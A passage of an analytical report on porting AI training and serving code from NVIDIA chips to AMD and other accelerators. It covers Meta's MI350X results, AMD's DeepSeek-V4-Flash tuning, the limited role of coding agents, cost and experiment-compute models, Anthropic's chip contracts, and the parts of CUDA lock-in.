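Zhang and colleagues provide much stronger evidence about training. Meta now trains recommendation models on tens of thousands of MI350X GPUs, though most models use only 8 to 64 at a time. These models combine huge tables of data about users and items with layers like those of a language model.

The communication library was one of the first obstacles, because AMD's RCCL was initially half as fast as NVIDIA's NCCL. One cause was a protocol that wrote data in units of 128 bytes. An AMD cache line holds 64, so each write was split in two. The engineers designed a new protocol with 64-byte packets, using 56 bytes for data and 8 for markers that signal that the data has arrived. This doubled the speed of two common collective operations. Other changes, including replacing the ring with direct transfers for small messages, helped bring RCCL within 10–15% of NCCL's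 speed.

Matrix multiplication was harder to fix. Some of Meta's models use TF32, which the MI350X doesn't support in hardware, so the chip has to do three BF16 multiplications instead. AMD's library also handles awkward matrix shapes less well than NVIDIA's. Recommendation models contain thousands of shapes, too many to tune one by one, so the engineers wrote Origami, a program that takes microseconds to predict a good tile size from the chip's cache sizes, memory speed and arithmetic rate. Kernels that use its choices reach 93% of the speed achieved by exhaustive tuning. Shapes change often in research, so a tool like this suits it better than a search that takes an hour per kernel.

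Meta's optimiser, Shampoo, also needed work. It learns in fewer steps than the more common Adam but has to compute the eigenvectors of large matrices at regular intervals. The engineers rewrote part of AMD's library for this operation and brought it close to the B200's speed at the matrix sizes Shampoo uses. A lab with an unusual optimiser can run into the same problem even if every kernel in its model runs well.

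The table gives the training speed of ten production models on the MI350X as a percentage of their speed on the same number of B200s:

| Model | GPUs | MI350X speed relative to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 82% |
| B | 8 | 114% |
| C | 64 | 121% |
| D | 64 | 98% |
| E | 64 | 94% |
| F | 128 | 92% |
| G | 64 | 92% |
| H | 64 | 96% |
| I | 80 | 102% |
| J | 24 | 130% |

Six of the ten models ran more slowly on AMD, and the median is 97%. Three models with large gains raise the geometric mean to 101.2%, which Zhang and colleagues describe as parity. TF32 explains most of Model A's deficit. Meta runs its B200s at reduced power, so another company could see a larger gap.

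These tests used the same batch size on both chips, which left some of the MI350X's memory unused. Larger batches raised Model E from 94% to 110% of the B200's speed. More memory also reduces the need for recomputation, in which the program discards activations to save space and calculates them again in the backward pass. A GPT-style language model with 1.3 billion parameters fitted on the MI350X without recomputation and trained at 96.4 examples per second. On the B200, the same model needed a lot of recomputation to fit and reached 71.5 examples per second.

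Using the memory well means changing the training setup as well as the code. Once the direct port of one post-ranking model ran correctly, Meta made training 1.26 times as fast on the same GPUs by using a larger batch, turning off recomputation and placing the data tables better. Faster kernels then brought training to 1.5 times the speed of the direct port.

Reliability took longer to improve. Meta's AMD machines suffered memory faults and other failures that appeared only at scale. The training failure rate has since fallen by more than half from its peak and is approaching the rate on NVIDIA machines. The most difficult fault is silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong number without crashing. Meta's software detects this by repeating a training step and comparing checksums. It then compares results across the GPUs in a machine and takes the machine out of service if one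 GPU's result differs from all the others. The same test on new machines catches more than twice as many corruption faults as AMD's health check. For models that Meta trains on both AMD and NVIDIA chips, the losses agree to within 0.3%.

### What agents contributed at Meta

Meta's agents worked mainly on compiling CUDA code for AMD and on tuning kernels. In one case, an agent dealt with the backward pass of an attention kernel that took twice as long on the MI350X as on the B200. The profiler showed that most of the time went on atomic additions, because several query heads were adding to the same gradients. Following Meta's written advice, the agent changed the kernel to collect each sum on the chip and write it out once. The time fell from 32 to 14 milliseconds, and the whole model trained 25% faster. By Amdahl's law, the old kernel must have taken about

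$$\frac{1 - 1/1.25}{1 - 14/32} \approx 36\%$$

of each training step. Few kernels offer this much room for improvement.

Meta has applied this method to dozens of Triton kernels, with a success rate above 80% and about a tenth of the development time. Zhang and colleagues credit agents with much less outside the kernels:

| Part of the system | Work described | Reported role of agents |
|---|---|---|
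| Compiling CUDA code for AMD | Fix errors, replace missing libraries | Agents write and test the fixes |
| Kernels | Profile and tune, including backward passes | Agents apply engineers' written advice |
| Matrix library and optimiser | New kernels, Origami, faster eigenvectors | None |
| Collective operations | New protocols and routes | None |
| Splitting, batch size and recomputation | Different choices for each model | None |
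| Failures and corrupted results | Monitor, repeat steps, remove bad machines | None |

Most programmers now use coding agents, so Meta's engineers may have used them for some of this other work without reporting it. But deciding what to build took knowledge of the network, the memory system and the failures that appear only in large runs. Most of those problems don't come up when an agent tests kernels on one GPU.

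### DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the problem of combining features

Recommendation models are quite different from language models, and compiler-generated kernels for Transformers still took about 30% longer on the MI350X than on the B200. AMD has published a detailed account of how it got DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large language model, to train quickly on 32 MI355X GPUs. The model has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them per token. Standard training code can't handle its combination of 43 layers that alternate between three kinds of attention, 256 experts in each layer, and four parallel streams that carry data past each layer, where most models have one.

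AMD's engineers began with a version that ran but had every optimisation switched off. They then added one improvement at a time and kept those already in place:

| Change | TeraFLOPS per GPU | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 439.5 | – |
| Merge chains of small operations | 875.4 | 99.2% |
| Rewrite attention in Gluon, a lower-level form of Triton | 917.0 | 4.8% |
| Rewrite attention again in FlyDSL, AMD's kernel language | 954.3 | 4.1% |
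| Use special kernels to send tokens to experts | 966.5 | 1.3% |
| Multiply for all local experts in one kernel | 1,042.6 | 7.9% |
| Merge the sending and the multiplying | 1,167.2 | 12.0% |
| Rebalance the layers and stop recomputation | 1,378.8 | 18.1% |

Altogether, training became 3.1 times as fast. The largest gain came from merging small operations that looked unimportant individually. One of them normalised a 4-by-4 matrix by launching 39 tiny kernels in a row. Rewriting attention, the focus of most kernel work, brought only about 9% in total, although one backward pass became 2.3 times as fast. An agent that chose its targets by reputation instead of from a profile would have started with attention, where the gain was smaller.

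The last row required no new kernels. AMD had divided the layers almost evenly among four pipeline stages, with 10 in the first and 11 in each of the others. But the last stage also has to calculate the loss and run an extra module that predicts a further token, so the other stages had to wait for it. Moving two of its layers to the middle stages made training 9.1% faster, and dropping recomputation alone made it 7.6% faster. Doing both made it 18.1% faster, slightly more than the sum, because each change removed waiting time that would have reduced the benefit of the other.

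The order of the changes matters too. Dropping recomputation takes 35 to 44 gigabytes more memory per GPU, so it fits only after the merged kernels have freed enough space. With all the changes in place, the run uses 261 of the 288 gigabytes on each GPU. A researcher who adds a few layers or trains on longer texts may have to turn recomputation back on and lose some of the speedup.

Some features can't be used together. The kernel that combines sending tokens with multiplying them replaces the two preceding optimisations in the table and can't run alongside them. It works only in BF16 and without tensor parallelism, and it doesn't support several common methods of balancing the load between experts. A team testing one of those methods has to use the slower kernels, which could distort a comparison between old and new methods.

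A kernel can combine too much work for the rest of the system. AMD's kernel library offers the whole expert layer as a single operation. The training program fetches weights before an operation starts and sends gradients when it ends, so both sets of expert weights would have to arrive before any calculation began. The engineers therefore left the kernels unchanged and made the training program run the layer in two stages, so that the second set of weights arrives while the first stage runs. In the backward pass, the program can send one set of gradients while it calculates the other.

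Testing every combination isn't practical, because ten independent on-off features allow 1,024 combinations and each test of this model occupies 32 GPUs. AMD's engineers retuned the layout and the recomputation by hand whenever a new kernel changed the balance, and they are building a program to do this automatically. An agent could probably handle this search too, since the score is just the time per step. At five minutes per trial, 100 trials would take about 270 chip-hours. AMD doesn't mention agents, so its account is evidence that the hardware can train such a model, but not that AI can do the port.

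The reported speed also needs care. Divided by the MI355X's peak of 2,500 teraFLOPS, the final 1,378.8 would mean a utilisation of 55%, far above the 21% that Reflection reached with Beam on NVIDIA GPUs. But AMD's timings point to a much lower number. Each step processes 256 texts of 4,096 tokens and takes about 8.5 seconds, so the 32 GPUs together train on about 123,000 tokens per second. The utilisation formula from the first section gives

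$$\frac{6 \times 13 \times 10^{9} \times 123{,}000}{32 \times 2.5 \times 10^{15}} \approx 12\%$$

Counting attention between tokens and the extra prediction module would raise this to roughly 14%. AMD's teraFLOPS figure implies over four times as many operations per token as the formula does. AMD doesn't explain how it counts operations, but the total may include work that this sparse model skips. The gains in the table should still hold because the model and the batch were the same at every step, but a comparison with another company's teraFLOPS would not be valid.

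The test was also easier than a real training run. Each measurement lasted only ten steps, so it shows nothing about failures or whether the loss falls as it should. The engineers forced the model to spread tokens evenly among the experts, which keeps the GPUs equally busy. They used the AdamW optimiser, while DeepSeek trained most of the model with Muon. They also froze the part that selects which earlier tokens to attend to, which AMD itself calls wrong for training from scratch. This code could be a good starting point, but a lab would have to run most of the checks in the previous section before relying on it.

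### Models trained on other chips

Several groups have completed whole training runs on non-NVIDIA chips. Google trains Gemini on TPUs, and Hu and colleagues trained two small language models on AMD GPUs with their HipKittens kernels. Fierce Network reports that AT&T used AMD hardware to train OTel 2.0, a set of open models for the telecoms industry released in July 2026, but does not give the number of chips or their utilisation. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study of pretraining a language model on AMD's MI300X, which includes advice on splitting a Transformer and recovering from faults. Meta has trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350X GPUs but has left the performance figures for a later paper.

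These runs show that the chips can train models, but they are weaker evidence about porting. Google developed its TPUs and the software for training Gemini together, so it never had to port that code from CUDA. A small lab with several years of CUDA code would have to. The closest published example of that task is Meta's, and Meta had AMD's engineers as co-authors, thousands of GPUs to test on and a large team of its own.

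## How much experiment compute a port adds

A port that passes its checks lets a lab run experiments on chips that it couldn't use for them before. The gain depends on four numbers for each type of chip. Multiplying them, and adding up the results for all types, gives the lab's usable experiment compute:

$$E = \sum_i N_i \times P_i \times u_i \times f_i$$

*N* is the number of chips of one type, *P* is the peak rate of each, *u* is the utilisation the research code reaches on them, and *f* is the share of their time that is free for research.

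A port changes *u*. If the research code doesn't run on TPUs, its utilisation there is zero, and the lab's TPUs add nothing to *E*. A functional port might raise *u* to 10%, and tuning might raise it to 30%. The peak rate stays the same. The number of chips grows only if the lab rents or buys more because it can now use them. The free share depends mainly on how much capacity customers need, though a lab has little reason to reserve chips for researchers whose code can't run on them.

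### A worked example

Suppose a lab has 60,000 NVIDIA chips that do nothing but research, at 40% utilisation. It also has 40,000 chips of another make, which serve customers half the time and are free for the other half. Every chip has a peak of one petaFLOPS. Before the port, experiments get

$$60{,}000 \times 1 \times 0.40 \times 1 = 24{,}000 \text{ petaFLOPS}$$

Agents then port the research code, which reaches 30% utilisation on the other chips. That adds

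$$40{,}000 \times 1 \times 0.30 \times 0.5 = 6{,}000 \text{ petaFLOPS}$$

Usable compute rises by 25%, although the lab has two thirds as many other chips as NVIDIA ones. The gain changes a lot with the two least certain numbers:

| Utilisation after the port | 25% of time free | 50% free | All free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 8% | 17% |
| 20% | 8% | 17% | 33% |
| 30% | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| 40% | 17% | 33% | 67% |

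Doubling the share of chip time that is free adds as much experiment compute as doubling utilisation, and a manager can do it without changing any kernels. At 10% utilisation, which a functional port might reach, the port adds only 8% to the lab's experiment compute unless the lab frees more chip time.

The figures of 40% on NVIDIA chips and 30% on the others are both optimistic. Reflection pretrained Beam at 21% on NVIDIA GPUs, and AMD's timings for DeepSeek-V4-Flash imply about 14% on the MI355X. But the percentage gain depends on the ratio of the two figures, so a lab that reaches 20% on NVIDIA chips and 15% on the others also gains 25%.

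### Chip time that the port uses up

Some of the new chip time goes into making the port. In the example, the free half of the 40,000 chips' time comes to about 175 million chip-hours a year. A fairly generous budget for the initial work could be:

| Task | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Tune 20 kernels, with 720 trials of 30 seconds each | 120 |
| Try 100 ways of splitting a model across 32 chips, at 5 minutes each | 270 |
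| Train a small model with 15 seeds, on 64 chips for a day each | 23,000 |
| Run a two-week test on 2,000 chips | 672,000 |

The total is about 695,000 chip-hours, or 0.4% of the free chip time in the first year. Nearly all of it is for the large test, which checks for faults that appear only across many machines, and very little is for kernel search. A university group with 64 chips would skip the large test, but the other three tasks would still occupy all its chips for 15 days.

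Research code keeps changing, so the lab has to repeat some of this work. If each week's changes need another 5,000 chip-hours of tuning and checks, that adds 260,000 chip-hours a year, which is still tiny. Delays reduce the gain more. If the port lags behind the NVIDIA version and can't run the current experiments 15% of the time, the gain falls from 6,000 petaFLOPS to 5,100. If the lab also repeats a tenth of the ported experiments on NVIDIA chips to check them, it loses another 510, leaving about 4,590. Usable compute then rises by 19% instead of 25%.

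New chip generations require more of the porting work to be repeated. Shan and colleagues explain that AMD's next accelerator, the MI455X, has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X and needs different kernels. It groups threads in sets of 32, as NVIDIA's chips do, so code that an agent has just adapted to groups of 64 must be changed back. It also has a bulk-copy unit almost identical to NVIDIA's, which AMD's earlier chips lacked. Later ports from CUDA may therefore be easier, but much of the tuning for the MI355X will be of little use on the MI455X.

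### A break-even rule

For a lab that pays for chips by the hour, the relevant price is the price per useful calculation. If a chip costs *p* per hour, moving work from NVIDIA chips to others saves money when

$$\frac{p_{\text{other}}}{P_{\text{other}} \times u_{\text{other}}} < \frac{p_{\text{NVIDIA}}}{P_{\text{NVIDIA}} \times u_{\text{NVIDIA}}}$$

Suppose an NVIDIA chip and another chip have the same peak rate, but the NVIDIA chip rents for $4.00 an hour and the other for $2.40. If the code reaches 40% of peak on the NVIDIA chip, it has to reach at least 40% × 2.40/4.00 = 24% on the other chip, or training there will cost more.

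At 30%, an hour on the other chip does as much work as three quarters of an hour on NVIDIA's, which would cost $3.00. The lab saves $0.60. It then has to recover the cost of the port itself, including salaries, the agents' bills and chip time:

$$\text{chip-hours to break even} = \frac{\text{cost of the port}}{\text{saving per chip-hour}}$$

A port that costs $300,000 breaks even after 500,000 chip-hours. With 1,000 chips that takes three weeks. With 50 chips it takes almost 14 months, and by then the research code has probably changed so much that the port needs redoing. Agents reduce the cost of a port, so a small lab breaks even sooner, but the code still has to reach 24%.

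### The chips Anthropic has contracts for

Anthropic is the best-documented example of a lab with many types of chip, because it published a prospectus before going public in November 2026. Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic's Infrastructure Commitments So Far* lists most of its contracts as of June, and AMD announced its own in July. The suppliers state sizes in gigawatts (GW), the electrical power of the data centres:

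| Supplier | Chips | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium | Up to 5 GW in all, nearly 1 GW of it by the end of 2026 |
| Google | TPU | Over 1 GW in 2026, about 3.5 GW more from 2027 |
| Microsoft | NVIDIA | Up to 1 GW |
| SpaceX | NVIDIA | Over 300 megawatts at the Colossus 1 site |
| AMD | MI455X | Up to 2 GW, with the first to start arriving in the first half of 2027 |

Anthropic has since enlarged some of these contracts. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that the company must pay Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, while Amazon is due $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Its deals with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Google and Amazon therefore account for about 58% of the total across these four companies. Cloud contracts also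 cover other services, so the sums can't be divided exactly by chip, but a lab whose code ran only on NVIDIA hardware could have used well under half of this capacity.

Most of that flexibility predates the recent AI ports. Forlini describes a software layer that assigns Anthropic's work to Trainium, TPU, NVIDIA and AMD chips, which the company says took years of significant investment to build. Claude's port of prompt processing to AMD's MI355X helped add a fourth type of chip to that layer.

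The prospectus also shows that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Research and development includes training the final models, so the share for experiments is smaller.

A port's value to a lab like this depends on whether the lab has idle chips, can rent more at a good price, or needs every chip for its customers.

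### A lab with idle chips

A lab with idle chips that it has already paid for gains the most. Each extra hour costs it almost nothing beyond electricity, so even 10% utilisation is worth having if porting the code uses less chip time than it makes available.

Long contracts can create this situation. Sean notes that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) raises the concern that these commitments would squeeze its margins if customer demand slowed. Research could then use the idle chips, but only if the code already ran on them, so a lab with such contracts has a reason to port its code while demand is still high.

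Anthropic doesn't seem to have much idle capacity now. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on compute under short-term contracts, which cost it significantly more than comparable multi-year ones. It probably wouldn't have paid that premium if it had spare chips.

Chips can also be busy and still do little useful work. SpaceX leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs. Converge Digest cites reports that training there had reached only about 11% utilisation, partly because of slow links to sites more than ten miles away. If a new tenant reached 22%, the site would do twice as much useful work with the same chips. That wouldn't require a port, since the GPUs are made by NVIDIA, but it shows how far the compute used in training can fall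 below the chips' specification.

### A lab that can rent other chips

Even if the lab has no idle chips, a port helps when another chip is cheaper per useful calculation. The cheapest chip may depend on the kind of experiment. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compared Amazon's Trainium2 with NVIDIA's GB200. It put NVIDIA well ahead on total cost per unit of effective training compute, but found Trainium2 highly competitive on the cost of memory bandwidth and of generating text.

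The specifications explain part of the difference. For each teraFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic, Trainium2 can read about 4.3 gigabytes per second from memory, compared with 3.2 for the GB200. Pretraining depends mainly on arithmetic, but reinforcement learning also involves generating many answers, which depends more on memory bandwidth. Ontiveros and colleagues think Anthropic chose Trainium2 for that reason. A lab could therefore gain by porting its reinforcement learning to Trainium2 and leaving pretraining on NVIDIA. Both chips have successors, so the lab should redo the comparison with current prices.

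The formula for *E* counts only arithmetic, so it can give the wrong ranking for memory-bound experiments. For these, the lab can replace the peak rate and utilisation with the measured number of experiments, or generated tokens, per chip-hour.

Prices also differ between buyers. Shan and colleagues describe deals that give OpenAI and Meta a stake in AMD worth up to about 105% of what they pay for its chips. The two companies get the full stake only if they buy enough chips and AMD's share price reaches $600. On those terms, a port to AMD would be worthwhile even at very low utilisation. AMD has also committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. A university that rents the same chips by the hour gets neither a stake in AMD nor an investment from it.

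A port is also useful because short-term capacity is expensive. Anthropic's $5.0 billion was about half of its compute spending in that quarter. A lab that can use several types of chip can ask more sellers when it needs capacity quickly, and can bargain better when it renews a contract. Forlini says Anthropic presents its mix of chips as a way to hold down costs and depend less on any one supplier. The company also warns in the prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it, could put their own compute needs first.

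### A lab that needs every chip for customers

When every chip is busy serving customers, the free share *f* is zero, and porting the training code adds no experiment compute by itself. Research gains only the chips that the lab takes away from serving.

Turning away paying customers to free up compute for experiments is expensive. Rijo puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. If serving took less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill, each dollar spent on serving brought in more than $5 of revenue on average. A lab would give up the least profitable requests first, and those presumably bring in less, but the experiment still has to be very valuable to justify losing them.

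Porting the serving software may be a better option than porting the training code. Suppose a lab moves its customer traffic from 10,000 NVIDIA chips to newly rented AMD chips. Researchers can then use the NVIDIA chips, which already run their code, and nobody has to port a backward pass or an optimiser. Claude's port of prompt processing could increase Anthropic's experiment compute in this way, even though it included no training code. A serving port is also easier to check, because the lab can compare the model's answers on the new chips with those from its existing machines.

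The lab still has to pay for the AMD chips, so a swap like this doesn't create compute. But it can make better use of the chips if the two types differ in what they do well. Suppose an AMD chip serves customers as fast as an NVIDIA chip but runs the research code half as fast. Then the lab should serve customers on the AMD chips and do research on the NVIDIA ones. It can make such choices more freely when more of its software runs on both.

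### Whether the world gains any compute

A lab that rents 10,000 more AMD chips has more experiment compute, but total experiment compute worldwide increases only if those chips would otherwise have stood idle, done less useful work or not existed.

Chip makers compete for the same scarce inputs. NVIDIA, AMD and Google all depend on TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, for advanced wafers and for the packaging that joins processor dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Only a few companies make that memory. In its announcement of the Anthropic contract, AMD lists manufacturing capacity, memory supply and substrates among the risks to its business.

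Memory is currently scarce enough to affect chip designs. AMD dropped its plan to attach up to a terabyte of slower memory directly to each MI455X, a change Shan and colleagues attribute to the shortage. NVIDIA's upcoming Rubin and the MI455X are the only accelerators due to ship with the newest memory, HBM4, in 2026. Rubin's production started later than planned because the memory makers had to rework HBM4 to reach the speed NVIDIA wanted.

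If these memory stacks are the limit, choosing AMD could even reduce the total. An MI455X uses 12 stacks and has a peak of 20 petaFLOPS in an 8-bit format. Rubin uses 8 stacks of the same capacity and has a peak of 17.5. With 1,200 stacks, manufacturers could build

- 100 MI455X chips, with a combined peak of 2,000 petaFLOPS, or
- 150 Rubin chips, with a combined peak of 2,625 petaFLOPS.

The AMD chips would have 24% less peak compute. In practice, the two companies don't compete for exactly the same memory stacks, because NVIDIA's target speed is 40% higher and AMD can use memory that would be too slow for Rubin. AMD's compute dies also come from TSMC's 2-nanometre process, while all competing accelerators use the 3-nanometre one, so only some of the wafers in an AMD order come from the supply NVIDIA needs. Both companies still need advanced packaging, and the MI455X has the largest package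 of its type.

Electricity can also limit the compute a port adds. Meta's MI350X chips needed 1,000 watts each to match B200s running at 750 watts. A data centre with a fixed power supply would therefore get about a quarter less training from MI350Xs than from B200s, though this counts only the chips' own power.

The counterargument is that demand changes what suppliers build. If customers can use AMD chips, AMD can sign larger contracts, and TSMC and the memory makers can expand with less risk that new factories will sit unused. A port also makes NVIDIA's rivals more credible, which could lower prices. Memory makers reworked HBM4 to meet NVIDIA's wishes, so they do respond to large buyers. Investors are also willing to finance capacity on this scale. Converge Digest describes a plan by Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone to fund more than 20 GW of AI infrastructure through 2028.

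This reply is stronger for the long run than for the next year or two, because new chip factories take years to build. Ports also change which chips people want more than they change how much compute people want in total. When manufacturers already sell everything they can produce, a new AMD customer mostly gets chips that would have gone to another data centre. AMD has also had problems producing its racks, and Shan and colleagues attribute the slow build-up partly to the large number of cables in each rack and to unreliable links between the chips.

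For the next year or two, the clearest gain in the world's useful compute comes from making better use of existing hardware. Moving code to idle chips, or raising utilisation from 10% to 20%, adds useful compute without requiring new chips. A better kernel raises utilisation on any chip, including NVIDIA's.

### From compute to research speed

More compute doesn't speed up research by the same percentage. Labs run their most promising experiments first, so extra compute goes to weaker ideas, and people still have to think about the results. A simple way to represent this is to assume that the rate of progress varies as a power of experiment compute:

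$$\text{progress} \propto E^{a}$$

With *a* = 0.5, a 25% increase in compute gives about 12% more progress (√1.25 ≈ 1.12), or about six extra weeks' worth over a year. The 19% increase that remained after delays and repeated experiments gives 9% more progress. The exponent *a* is a guess. A 25% increase in compute gives 7% more progress if *a* is 0.3 and 17% if *a* is 0.7.

People disagree about how strongly compute limits AI research. One argument for a strong limit is that methods that work on small models may fail on large ones, so a lab has to test some of them near the size of its best model. If that model grows as fast as the lab's compute, the lab can never run more of these tests, however many chips it buys. Anthropic similarly says in its prospectus, as quoted by Forlini, that its ability to develop and improve frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized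 compute". Anthropic has a reason to say this, because it is asking investors for money to buy chips, but its spending is consistent with the claim.

The opposing argument is that labour can get more research out of the same compute. Better researchers choose more informative experiments, stop failing runs early and learn more from each result. They also write faster code, so the same chips complete more experiments. If AI can supply this labour cheaply, a lab could make rapid progress with the chips it has. Porting is an example, since agents' work lets a lab do research on chips it could not use for that before.

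The two sides implicitly assume different relationships between labour *L* and compute. If one can replace the other, progress might follow

$$\text{progress} \propto E^{0.5} \times L^{0.5}$$

A hundred times as much labour then gives ten times as much progress with no extra chips. But if each experiment needs a fixed amount of both, progress depends on whichever is scarcer:

$$\text{progress} \propto \min\left(\frac{E}{e},\ \frac{L}{l}\right)$$

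Here *e* and *l* are the compute and labour that one experiment needs. Once a lab has enough labour to keep its chips busy, more labour adds nothing.

In the second model, 25% more compute gives 25% more progress if cheap AI labour has made compute the scarce input, but no extra progress if labour is scarce. A port might therefore be worth more as agents get better at research, until the chips run out.

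Some recent evidence suggests that AI labour does speed up work. Shan and colleagues say that agents let their team of two or three engineers fix and improve model-serving software at a rate that would have been impossible three to six months earlier. In its amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo, Anthropic warns that it may soon meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Neither statement separates the effect of labour from that of compute, and Anthropic was adding chips very quickly at the same time.

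### AMD's shortage of test chips

AMD, for example, has added AI agents to its software teams faster than it has added the GPUs those agents need to test their code. Shan and colleagues call the lack of stable test machines the main complaint of AMD's engineers and one of the two greatest risks to the company's progress against NVIDIA.

AMD has enough GPUs for tests on a single machine, but not for tests across several. Much of the capacity is temporary, so teams have to move their tests between cloud providers. In July 2026, the engineers working on the serving framework vLLM had nearly 90% as many mandatory tests as NVIDIA. Managers then took some of their machines for other work, and the team lost much of its progress.

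The next chip, the MI455X, will make the shortage worse because it needs different kernels, so AMD has to test its software on both generations. AMD had planned to run nightly tests of two serving frameworks on the new chip by July, but the date slipped to October, with some hope of finishing earlier. Code for new hardware was arriving faster than AMD could test it. For example, PyTorch added support for the MI455X without any automatic tests on that chip.

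Simulation could reduce the number of GPUs that agents need. Shan and colleagues mention DynoSim, a tool that simulates serving across many machines, for this purpose. Agents can also share machines better or do more checks on ordinary processors before asking for a GPU. This labour gets more out of the same compute, as in the optimistic argument above, but only up to a point, because someone eventually has to run the software on the real chip. AMD also has to weigh keeping each GPU for testing against selling it.

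A lab with a port faces a smaller version of the same problem. In the example, an average of 20,000 of the other chips are free. If agents' tests occupy 2,000 of them, the port adds 5,400 petaFLOPS instead of 6,000.

### Why the rise happens only once

A port raises experiment compute but doesn't make it grow faster afterwards. In the example, utilisation on the other chips goes from zero to 30%, and usable compute rises by 25%. The lab can't repeat that gain with the same chips. Further tuning might raise their utilisation to 40%, adding another 2,000 petaFLOPS, but each improvement leaves less room for the next. The lab also has to maintain the port to keep the gain as the research code changes.

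If the lab then doubles its stock of both types of chip each year, its experiment compute stays 25% higher than it would be without the port. That percentage rises only if the lab's stock of non-NVIDIA chips grows faster than its stock of NVIDIA chips. This could happen at Anthropic, where much of the capacity due from 2027 consists of TPUs and AMD chips.

Compared with the growth of the leading labs, a 25% rise is small. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. At Anthropic's rate, spending rises by 25% in

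$$\frac{\ln 1.25}{\ln 4} \approx 0.16 \text{ years}$$

or about two months. Spending isn't the same as compute, particularly when half of it goes on expensive short-term contracts, but the comparison gives a sense of scale. Anthropic's future payments point the same way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion, mostly for computing, falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, compared with about $40 billion a year at the third quarter's rate.

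If a lab has a fixed budget and can't buy more chips next year, a port that adds 25% to its experiment compute may be its largest increase for some time, provided it has non-NVIDIA chips to use and can check that the ported code is correct.

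## Whether CUDA still limits who can do AI research

Researchers worried about depending on particular chips long before AI agents could port code. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. One of her main examples was neural networks. Researchers had the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but training took enormous numbers of matrix multiplications, which the processors of the time were bad at doing in parallel. Most of the field worked on other approaches until researchers adapted GPUs, originally developed for video games, to train neural networks.

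Hooker warned that the problem would get worse as chips became more specialised. She later co-authored the study by Mince and colleagues that measured it by running PyTorch's tests on GPUs and TPUs. If an idea depends on a function that runs ten times slower on the available chip, a researcher may drop the idea for reasons unrelated to its merit.

Chips also influence the design of successful models. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues that DeepSeek shaped its model's experts for NVIDIA's Hopper chips and that TPUs therefore run the model poorly. An agent could translate every kernel of such a model correctly and still produce a slow port, because the model's design doesn't suit the new chip.

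### The parts of CUDA lock-in

Agents have made some parts of CUDA lock-in much cheaper to overcome and hardly touched others:

| Part | What keeps researchers on NVIDIA chips | What agents have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Years of tuned CUDA code | Porting and tuning cost far less |
| Libraries | Ready-made code for many fields | Small libraries are easy to replace, large ones are not |
| Debugging tools | Mature profilers and error checkers | Little, and agents need these tools too |
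| Large-cluster software | Fast, reliable exchange of data | Little evidence of change |
| Automated testing | Open-source projects test on NVIDIA first | Tests are easier to write, but running them takes more chips |
| Skilled people | Few engineers can write fast kernels | Each engineer gets more done |
| Licence terms | Limits on translating compiled programs | Nothing |
| Publishing habits | New methods come out for CUDA first | The wait for a port can be shorter |

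Opinions differ even on kernels. In *CUDA Proves Nvidia Is a Software Company*, a May 2026 essay for Wired, Sheon Han writes that coding agents "still hobble through kernel code". That fits models that get a single attempt, but most of the agents that could compile and test their work solved nearly all the PyTorch-to-HIP tasks in AMD's benchmark.

NVIDIA's libraries are harder to catch up with because the company keeps improving them. In Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20*, Ian Buck, who led the creation of CUDA, says 400 NVIDIA engineers spent four months speeding up one model, DeepSeek-R1, on the company's GB200 system. They made it four times as fast on the same hardware, using 38 major optimisations and a 4-bit number format. Buck says 95% of what they learned applies to every other model too, which means many NVIDIA customers benefit without doing the work themselves.

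Cluster software for AMD GPUs shows a similar lag. Shan and colleagues report that since early 2024, open-source software for NVIDIA GPUs has been able to process prompts and generate answers on separate machines while spreading a model's experts over many GPUs. AMD first published instructions for doing both in January 2026, and much of its further work depends on five or six engineers. The software is for serving models, but researchers also use it in reinforcement learning.

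NVIDIA can influence how quickly rivals catch up. In 2025 it told SemiAnalysis that it would not help AMD adapt its communication library to a coming redesign of NVIDIA's own, NCCL. In 2026 the maintainers of NIXL, another NVIDIA library for moving data between machines, agreed to accept AMD's code and merged the first of it in June.

Automated tests matter because one developer's change can break code that worked the day before. *AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) reports that PyTorch's automated tests didn't run on any of AMD's MI300X GPUs until after December 2024. By April 2025 AMD had added some, but its GPUs passed only 77% of the compiler tests in which data shapes change, compared with over 90% for NVIDIA. Researchers often change data shapes, so they are likely to run into these failures.

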